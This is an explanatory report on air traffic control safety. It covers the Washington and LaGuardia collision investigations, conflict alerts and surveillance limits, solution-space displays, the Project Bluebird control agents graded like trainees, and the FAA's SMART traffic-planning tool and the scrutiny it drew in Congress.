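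The board next cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep visually clear of the jet, and then the tower team's loss of situation awareness and degraded performance. It attributed the team's problems to the workload of the combined positions and the lack of any process for assessing risk during a shift, and concluded that these problems led to inadequate traffic advisories and the missing safety alerts. It also blamed the Army for not making its pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. The helicopter had been flying above the route's maximum height.

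The order of the causes is well supported. In 2013 a helicopter and an airplane nearly collided in the same place. Soper reports that a working group of tower staff proposed moving or removing Route 4, and the FAA did not act. The FAA also did not accept a proposal to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. Moving the route would have protected the jet even if the helicopter crew misidentified it, the radio failed and the controller was looking elsewhere. A better alert would still have depended on a tired or busy person responding correctly within 20 seconds.

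The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In two of these, it asked the FAA to make controllers' conflict alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to the severity of the conflict, and then to train controllers to use them. The board also wants cockpit traffic warnings to announce the other aircraft's direction, height and distance instead of just "Traffic", and technology that warns when one radio transmission has blocked another. In March 2025, long before the final report, it had urged the FAA to close the dangerous stretch of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings.

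### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

Fourteen months after the Washington collision, Jazz Aviation flight 646, operated for Air Canada, was arriving at LaGuardia from Montréal with 76 people on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), published in April, describes the sequence of events but gives no probable cause.

Seven emergency vehicles heading to an airplane that had declared an emergency near a terminal had to cross runway 4. Two controllers, the normal number for that shift, were in the tower, with 18 and 19 years' experience. The more senior one was organising the emergency response. The other was directing landings and take-offs and had also taken over radio instructions to ground traffic. Delays had pushed arrivals and departures after 10 p.m. to more than double the number scheduled, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

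The lead vehicle's first call to the tower went unheard because someone else was transmitting. The crew of a fire truck with the call sign Truck 1 then took over the request.

| Time (p.m.) | Flight 646 | Truck 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11:35:07 | Receives clearance to land, 5 miles out | Still near the fire station |
| 11:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Waiting 460 feet from the runway as red warning lights come on |
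| 11:37:04 | About 4,400 feet from the crossing, 130 feet up | Receives clearance to cross |
| 11:37:11 | Passes the start of the runway | 410 feet from the runway, at 12 mph |
| 11:37:17 | Touches down 1,450 feet from the crossing | Past the stop line, at 24 mph |
| 11:37:20 | Brakes and reverse thrust on | Just over 100 feet from the runway, at 29 mph |
| 11:37:22 | 400 feet from the crossing | Entering the runway, at 30 mph |

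They collided about two seconds later. The airplane's last recorded speed was 104 mph. Besides the two deaths, 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries.

The controller cleared the jet to land and, 1 minute and 57 seconds later, cleared the truck to cross. By then the jet was about 20 seconds from the crossing. He seems to have realised the mistake within about ten seconds. After giving a taxi instruction to another airplane, he told the truck to stop, and he repeated the call at 11:37:20.

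### Why the surface surveillance system gave no alert

LaGuardia's tower had ASDE-X, a system that combines radar with signals from transponders, the devices that report an aircraft's identity and help receivers locate it. ASDE-X shows controllers a map of the airport's surface and sounds an alert when it predicts a conflict on a runway. To predict conflicts, it needs a track for each object, which is a reliable record of the object's position and movement.

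The jet had a transponder but none of the seven vehicles did, so the system could track them only by radar. They were standing close together, and their radar images kept merging and separating. At the time of the accident, the display showed the seven vehicles as two targets. The system could not establish a high-confidence track, so it could not match Truck 1's path with the jet's.

An example shows why the software requires a reliable track before it issues an alert. Two parked trucks stand 50 feet apart. The radar detects both, then a second later shows a single blob halfway between them. Software that treated the blob as the first truck would calculate that the truck had moved 25 feet in a second, or 17 mph. Beside a runway, it might sound an alert for a vehicle that had not moved. Waiting for a reliable track prevents many false alerts of this kind, but it also means that a group of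 vehicles without transponders may get no protection.

Technicians had done the system's weekly maintenance the day before, and nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that it broke down. According to FOD News, a trade site, federal regulators had flagged this surveillance gap a year earlier.

### The red lights and the calls to stop

The same system also controlled red lights set into the taxiway, which warn traffic that the runway is in use. They came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck and stayed on until the truck reached the runway's edge. They are designed to go out two or three seconds before an airplane reaches each crossing. The lights depend only on the airplane's track, so the confusion over the vehicles did not affect them.

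John Cox, a former airline pilot, told the Associated Press that the truck's crew should have stopped for the lights whatever the controller had said. Jeff Guzzetti, another safety expert, thought the lights may have been hard to see on a dark, wet surface. A crew with both an explicit clearance and a red light also has to decide which to follow, and emergency crews are in a hurry.

Cox doubted that the truck could have stopped in time, because it had reached 29 mph before the runway. He is probably right about the second call. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at a modest 0.3 g, the truck would have needed about 160 feet to stop, and only about 100 feet remained. But the first call came earlier. Even at 11:37:17, the truck was going 24 mph some 220 feet from the runway, and under the same assumptions it could have stopped in about 120 feet. The truck's turret operator heard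 "stop stop stop" but did not know whom the controller meant. He understood only when he heard "Truck 1", and then noticed that they were already on the runway.

The preliminary report does not establish why the controller cleared the truck, how much the doubled workload mattered, or whether the truck's crew saw the lights. Investigators had not yet downloaded data from the truck's recorder or from the tablet that displayed airport traffic to its crew. The tablet could sound an alert near a runway but could not predict a collision. The jet's cockpit recorder picked up the truck's request and clearance to cross, so the pilots could have heard them. It is unknown whether they took them in while landing, with 20 seconds to go.

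### A late alert and a missing one

In both towers, a controller working two positions gave a routine approval, turned to other traffic, and came back to find that the approval had become dangerous. The Atlanta controllers had identified fewer than a quarter of the aircraft still carrying out an instruction, and a landing clearance is also an instruction that takes time to carry out.

The alert at Washington sounded so readily that it was a poor indication of danger, while the system at LaGuardia required so much certainty that it did not sound at all. Changing how readily the software sounds an alert only exchanges one problem for the other, but better information can reduce both. At LaGuardia, that would mean putting transponders on the vehicles. At Washington, the software already tracked both aircraft well, but it did not show the controller how severe the conflict was, and nothing could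 show him that the helicopter's crew had probably not found the right airplane.

Transponders might have gained less time at LaGuardia than the lack of an alert suggests. A conflict alert could not have come until the truck began to move at 11:37:07. The controller called "stop" within roughly eight seconds of that, so a perfect alert might have come only a few seconds sooner. Those seconds would still have been valuable, because the truck was speeding up throughout. Any earlier warning would have had to respond to the clearance itself. The system had already switched on the red lights by then, but it worked from radar and transponders and had no record of the clearance.

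## Conflict aids, solution-space displays and AI agents for air traffic controllers

The conflict alert at Washington sounded 26 seconds before the collision. Other tools are designed to help controllers minutes or hours earlier, when a small turn or a later departure is enough to prevent a problem. Van Paassen and colleagues describe air traffic control as nested tasks on different time scales, from keeping aircraft apart now to managing the flow of traffic hours ahead. Designers have generally built each ecological display for only one of these time scales.

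The tools also differ in how much they leave to the controller. A conflict probe finds conflicts, and a solution-space display shows which manoeuvres would avoid them. The AI agents of Project Bluebird, a British research programme, issue the instructions themselves. SMART, which the FAA began using in September 2026, advises the managers who plan the flow of traffic and is not used to separate aircraft.

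### A conflict probe that misses a conflict

A conflict probe applies the earlier calculation for two aircraft 50 miles apart to every pair in a sector, and lists the pairs predicted to come too close. It looks further ahead than a conflict alert, which typically gives about two minutes' warning en route, so small errors matter more. If the probe's figure for one aircraft's speed is wrong by 10 knots, the aircraft's predicted position will be off by a third of a mile after two minutes and by 3.3 miles, two-thirds of the minimum separation, after 20. Engineers can allow for this by listing every pair predicted to pass within 8 or 9 miles, but controllers will then see warnings of many conflicts that never happen. With a tighter limit, the probe will miss some real ones.

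Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict aid on experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulated traffic flew under Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose their own routes and share decision-making with controllers. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

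The second experiment is relevant to the dispute over automation in reactor control rooms. Wickens and colleagues had objected that the procedure system in Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator never failed. In the second experiment the automation did fail, and the professionals using it did worse than they would have done unaided. However, one conflict is not enough to estimate how much worse controllers usually do.

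A conflict probe that misses some conflicts can still help controllers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers working alone catch 90 per cent of conflicts in good time. With a probe, they catch 99 per cent of the conflicts it lists but only 50 per cent of those it misses. If the probe misses one conflict in 20, controllers catch 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 50, or about 97 per cent overall. They would do worse with the probe than without it only if it missed more than about 18 per cent of conflicts.

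That calculation treats all conflicts as equally hard to detect, which they aren't. A probe that works from planned routes will probably miss conflicts caused by a late instruction or an unexpected turn, and controllers find some of these hard to detect too. The average over all conflicts could therefore improve while the most dangerous ones became more likely to be missed.

### What the solution-space diagram shows

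A controller who learns of a conflict still has to work out how to resolve it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology designed the solution-space diagram to show which headings and speeds are safe for a given aircraft.

When a controller selects an aircraft on a solution-space display, a ring appears around it. Direction from the centre represents heading and distance represents speed, so each point in the ring is one combination that the aircraft could fly. The ring's inner edge marks the aircraft's minimum speed and its outer edge the maximum. The software shades every combination that would lead to a loss of separation. If the aircraft's current heading and speed fall in a shaded area, the controller looks for an unshaded point nearby.

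The geometry is simple enough to work through with the same two aircraft. Aircraft A is flying east at 480 knots. Aircraft B, 50 miles away to the south-east, is flying north at 420 knots, and they will pass 3.8 miles apart. Let **r** be B's position relative to A, d the distance between them, and **u** = **v**_A − **v**_B the velocity of A relative to B. If both aircraft hold their course and speed, A's closest distance to B will be d × sin(α), where α is the angle between **u** and **r**. They lose separation if A is closing on B and

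α < arcsin(5/d).

At 50 miles the limit is 5.7 degrees. The headings and speeds that break it form a wedge in the diagram, and the point of the wedge is B's own heading and speed. (If A matched B's velocity exactly, the distance between them would never change.)

At 480 knots, the wedge covers every heading from 17.4 degrees left of A's present course to 2.5 degrees right of it. A right turn of 3 degrees therefore takes A safely behind B. A left turn of 10 degrees, which might look just as sensible on the radar map, would bring the aircraft within 1.2 miles of each other. A could also hold its course and slow to 456 knots. Speeding up would help only above 695 knots, which is faster than airliners fly.

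The wedge widens as the aircraft get closer. The table shows the smallest turn that would keep them 5 miles apart, assuming A turns instantly.

| Minutes from now | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Turn needed to the right | Turn needed to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 2.5° | 17.4° |
| 2 | 28.8 | 4.4° | 29.5° |
| 3 | 18.4 | 7.1° | 44.7° |
| 4 | 8.2 | 18.2° | 76.8° |

A conflict probe would list the pair throughout the four minutes. The diagram also shows that the right turn is much easier, and that it gets harder each minute. The display shows the limits on what the aircraft can safely do, and the controller chooses within them. This is the approach of ecological interface design, which the DURESS experiments tested on a heated-water process.

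The geometry above assumes that B's course and speed stay constant, so a wedge drawn for the turning jet at Washington would have been in the wrong place. In a busy sector, a dozen wedges may overlap and leave little of the ring clear, although the controller can then see how few options remain.

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes two related displays. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the stretches of an aircraft's track where it would be in conflict. The Travel Space Representation shows where a controller could add one waypoint, a point the aircraft flies through on its way back to its route. Suppose an aircraft flying at 480 knots has 100 miles to go and may arrive up to five minutes late. It can fly up to 40 extra miles, so the waypoint can be anywhere that makes the two legs add up to 140 miles or less. Those points fill an ellipse reaching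 49 miles to each side of the direct route, and the display marks the parts of it that would cause a conflict.

According to Zou and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, these displays support controllers effectively, largely because they are easy to interpret. But they don't necessarily make traffic flow more efficiently, and controllers using them often settle for solutions that are safe but longer than necessary. The benefit is modest, but a safety display should probably put safety before efficiency.

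Controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace over part of north-west Europe, have had the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display since 2024. It works on the same principle as the solution-space diagram. Nuclear plants have been much slower to install ecological displays. One reason may be that the solution-space diagram needs only the positions and velocities that a radar centre already has, while a balance display may need new flow meters. The diagram can also be shown on top of the existing radar picture. Van Paassen and colleagues recommend adding new displays to the old ones at first because aviation training and instruments are highly standardised.

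### Whether controllers accept a machine's advice

Some aids also recommend a particular manoeuvre. Zou and colleagues note that many such tools exist but few have reached operational use, because controllers have not accepted them. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, examined one possible reason, which is that a machine may solve conflicts in a different style from the controller it advises. For instance, one controller might habitually turn the faster aircraft behind the slower one, while another prefers to turn both a little.

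Westin, with Clark Borst of Delft and the human factors researcher Brian Hilburn, tested this with professional controllers on a simulator that included a solution-space diagram. They first recorded how each controller solved a set of conflicts. Later they gave the controllers the same conflicts in disguised form, together with advice that seemed to come from a computer. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but also workable one.

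Controllers accepted the advice more often, and responded to it faster, when it matched their own earlier solution. They still rejected some of their own solutions. People don't always solve the same problem the same way, and some controllers may have been wary of any advice from a machine.

The experiment was well designed because the two kinds of advice differed in style but were both workable. That also means it can't show that giving controllers advice in their own style makes them safer. If a machine copied the habits of a controller who tends to overlook aircraft climbing from below, its advice would have the same weakness, and the controller would be inclined to accept it. Designers would also need to know whether controllers still reject bad advice when it comes in a familiar style. Copying each controller's style seems most useful when a tool is new and people are deciding whether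 to use it.

### Planning a whole path

A display that allows only one extra waypoint doesn't always offer a conflict-free route through heavy traffic. Zou and colleagues turned the solution space into a path-planning program that can use up to five waypoints. It searches a grid of points across the sector, works out which points the aircraft can reach without a conflict, and looks for the route with the least delay. Because the program searches the same regions a controller would see on a solution-space display, it can show why it ruled out a point and which aircraft is in the way.

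They tested it on a simulated sector based on Maastricht's Delta sector, with 2 to 20 aircraft at 35,000 feet and 100 random scenarios for each number of aircraft. The program planned the aircraft one at a time, and each had to avoid those already planned. The table shows results for the faster of two versions of the search, on a 5-mile grid, with three ways of checking for conflicts.

| How the program checks for conflicts | Aircraft that found a conflict-free path | Average time to plan one path |
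|---|---|---|
| Predicted closest distance between aircraft | 99.7% | 12.5 milliseconds |
| Shaded conflict zones, as on a display | 98.5% | 3.7 milliseconds |
| Time intervals when each grid point is free | 91.6% | 2.3 times as long as conflict zones |

Zou and colleagues favour the conflict zones for their speed, but people take roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds to respond, so a controller would not notice the difference between 4 and 13 milliseconds. Conflict zones also left more than four times as many aircraft without a path as the more accurate method did, and those aircraft continued on their direct route. The more accurate method therefore looks like the better choice on a 5-mile grid. Conflict zones are a stronger option on finer grids, where they kept the time per path below 100 milliseconds, and they are also easier to draw on a screen.

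Limiting the program to one waypoint reduced its success rate significantly as traffic grew, which supports the case for longer paths. But the simulation kept every aircraft at the same altitude and a constant speed, with instant turns and no wind. A real controller would often resolve a conflict by moving one aircraft up or down 1,000 feet.

No controllers took part in the study, so its claim that the design is easy to understand is untested, and there is some reason to doubt it. Someone using the solution-space diagram has to look at the shaded areas to choose a heading, while someone who receives a finished path with five waypoints can accept it without looking at them. The program therefore moves from analysing information to choosing an action, the step at which proponents of the lumberjack hypothesis think people begin to lose situation awareness. An experiment would be needed to find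 out whether the shading keeps controllers involved.

### Project Bluebird's agents take a trainee's test

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, builds AI agents that control the traffic. Its researchers say that no system in operation yet makes a controller's decisions automatically, and that the closest is ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype.

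Academic studies usually score AI agents by counting conflicts or delays in a simplified airspace. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, instead assessed two agents much as NATS assesses its trainees. NATS trainees take a five-month basic course that follows requirements set by the British regulator. They work through about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take exercises they haven't seen before. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

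Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course for machines, with the help of working controllers and instructors. They left out communication and human factors because the agents send instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots. They also fixed in advance the height agreed with neighbouring sectors for each aircraft leaving Medway, so agents had to meet these heights but not negotiate them.

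The agents worked in BluebirdDT, a digital twin (detailed simulation) of British airspace. To check that its exercises matched those at the college, the researchers fed BluebirdDT the instructions that real trainees had given and compared the resulting flight paths with those from the college. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile or less, and at least 92 per cent of aircraft in each exercise stayed within limits that instructors considered harmless.

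Hawk followed a decision tree of rules that its developers drew up from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon represented each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and heights, and used an optimisation program to adjust them until the routes were safe and efficient. Neither agent was a language model or had learned from data.

Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then graded each competency from the reports taken together. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

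| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed in January. Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit heights a fixed requirement of the optimisation. In the individual runs, Hawk scored higher on controlling because its solutions resembled those that instructors teach, while Falcon's were often efficient but less orderly. The controllers in Westin's study had a similar preference to the instructors, although regularity is also useful when other people have to follow what an agent is doing.

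Between the two rounds, Hawk's developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and to position aircraft in advance. The August grades show that these changes worked on the exercises. However, Hawk seems to have taken the same three exercises both times, and its developers had read detailed reports on its first attempt before the second. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to new traffic.

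### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, but the assessor failed both on safety. In Falcon's exercises "there were multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured", and Hawk's report listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing tracks and one needs to climb through the other's altitude. The trainee should stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have safely passed, rather than allow the full climb and watch, expecting the other aircraft to have passed by then. The two then stay apart even if the radio fails or the pilot is slow to respond.

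The 50-mile example shows why instructors insist on this. If B holds 450 knots, the aircraft pass with half a mile more than the minimum separation, but if B slows by 30 knots, they break the minimum. Counting losses of separation would not distinguish an agent that relied on B keeping its speed and was lucky from one that had made sure the aircraft would stay separated.

This is the most useful result of the trial, because a count of conflicts would have given both agents full marks. It depends on instructors' judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). That is well above chance, and agreement was no worse for agents than for trainees, but a single instructor's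 grade could easily have been different. The college reduces this problem by using several reports and a separate assessor.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a later Bluebird design that builds in the instructors' idea of safety. Before issuing an instruction, Mallard simulates every plan over the next hour of traffic with different winds and slow pilot responses, and checks what would happen if it lost contact with the aircraft for 15 minutes. If a plan fails, Mallard tries another from a list of standard strategies, then simulates the whole sector again in case the change has caused a new conflict.

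Such searches quickly become too large. If controllers can choose among 72 headings, in steps of 5 degrees, and 20 heights, one aircraft has 1,440 options and two have over two million combinations. Mallard restricts aircraft to fixed GPS routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side. With three tracks and 20 heights, one aircraft has 60 options and a pair has 3,600, ignoring changes of speed. However, Mallard works only in airspace with such routes. Kent and colleagues report only walkthroughs with British controllers and tests in simplified scenarios, so nobody yet knows how Mallard would do on the trainee assessment.

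### Supervising an agent that controls traffic

Carvell and colleagues hope their framework will prepare the way for controllers and agents to work together, but the trial tested the agents on their own. The instructors watched and graded but did not have to intervene, so the results do not show whether a controller could supervise Hawk safely.

Hawk's report suggests how hard that might be. One unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in 90 minutes of traffic is about one error every 13 minutes. None caused a loss of separation, so a supervisor waiting for two aircraft to come too close would have seen nothing wrong. To catch the errors, the supervisor would have had to check what might happen after each instruction if a pilot responded slowly, which is most of the work of controlling the sector.

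Supervisors may also lose track of instructions that aircraft are still carrying out, as the Atlanta controllers did with the replays. An agent like Hawk could list these instructions on the screen. Because such an agent follows fixed rules, the reasons for its decisions should also be easier to display than a neural network's.

A fair trial of supervision would put qualified controllers in charge of an agent for a full shift, let it make a few realistic errors, and measure how many they caught and how soon. It would also compare them with controllers handling the same traffic by hand. If catching the agent's errors took as much attention as handling the traffic by hand, the agent would not have saved the controllers any effort.

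An agent that could pass the safety grade would be more useful, but its supervisors would get little practice at taking over, the problem Bainbridge described in process plants. The basic course is also only the first stage of training, so an agent that passed it would match a beginner who isn't yet allowed to handle real aircraft.

### SMART, a planning tool for traffic managers

The FAA's AI system, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), has a different job from these agents. It forecasts where traffic will exceed what airports and airspace can handle, and suggests other routes and departure times. The FAA calls these problems "conflicts", but they are mostly clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, not pairs of aircraft about to come too close.

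The FAA's argument for SMART, in the fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, is that airlines and the agency plan from different data and on different timetables, so a problem may become apparent only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. A shared forecast would let them agree on a route or departure time earlier, when more options are open.

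SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse its output and send recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. According to Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, the software uses machine learning to make predictions and does not generate text. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI".

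Air Space Intelligence built SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The FAA began using it on 21 September 2026 around Reagan, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported at the time that its purpose was to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres.

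The FAA announced that 180 flights had by then taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, and a total saving of 30 hours of flying time and about 14,000 gallons. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026), the FAA did not explain what it had compared the flights with. The FAA also did not publish how often local managers accepted the recommendations.

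The comparison matters because an estimate of time saved requires a guess at what would have happened on the original route. If that guess came from SMART, overestimating the original route's delay would make its advice look better. The FAA could avoid this by acting on a random half of the recommendations that managers accept and comparing delays between the two halves. If delays vary by about 30 minutes from flight to flight, 180 flights in each half would give a standard error of about 3 minutes, so a saving of 10 minutes would very likely be detected. At the Washington rate, this would take about 100 days.

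### The union's statement and the questions in Congress

Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, the day after the launch, that the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, had told FLYING it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. Airlines had taken an active part and largely supported the system, but the union said it could not judge how SMART would affect its members. The union's absence means that the FAA went without the organised advice of the people who handle the traffic SMART rearranges, though, as Nelson points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, it does not establish that nobody tested the tool.

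On 9 October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, they had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they wanted the auditors to examine the FAA's risk assessments and whether it had set measurable standards for safety and reliability, among other things.

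The third letter, on 24 November, followed the national expansion, which came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reported that the members asked what data had justified the expansion and what would happen to air traffic control if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace, and gave the agency until 30 November to reply. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reported that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the members directly.

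The members' letter presented the nationwide halt to flights on 13 November, three days after the expansion, as a reason for public distrust. The FAA attributed the halt to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as the cause, since the software does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. None of these accounts links the halt to SMART.

Some of the worries in the letters do not apply well to SMART. The members feared that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a fault people associate with systems that generate text. A forecasting system is more likely to put a storm in the wrong place or underestimate traffic. The members' questions about performance standards apply to any forecasting system, and the FAA could answer them with figures.

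FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave the agency's fullest public answer to a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded the tool because airlines and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He said the agency had assigned a safety officer to the project and kept the software separate from the systems in towers and en route centres. He also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan to divert, and said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it.

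Davis reports that transport officials had earlier said testing, training and assessments came before the expansion. Both accounts can be true if the testing covered whether the software worked and the validation covers whether its advice is good. But when Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not name any. SMART might have helped in the storm, but the FAA would need to compare that case with the occasions when the forecast was wrong.

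Keeping SMART separate from controllers' systems limits the harm it can do. A failure in its software can't blank a radar screen or issue an instruction to a pilot, and a local manager can refuse its advice. SMART can still affect controllers, because a flight it moves out of one sector has to go through another. If the traffic forecast for that sector is too low, its controllers get more aircraft than their managers planned for. The FAA could check for this by comparing the traffic SMART predicted in each sector with the traffic that arrived, and by asking controllers whether they noticed a difference.
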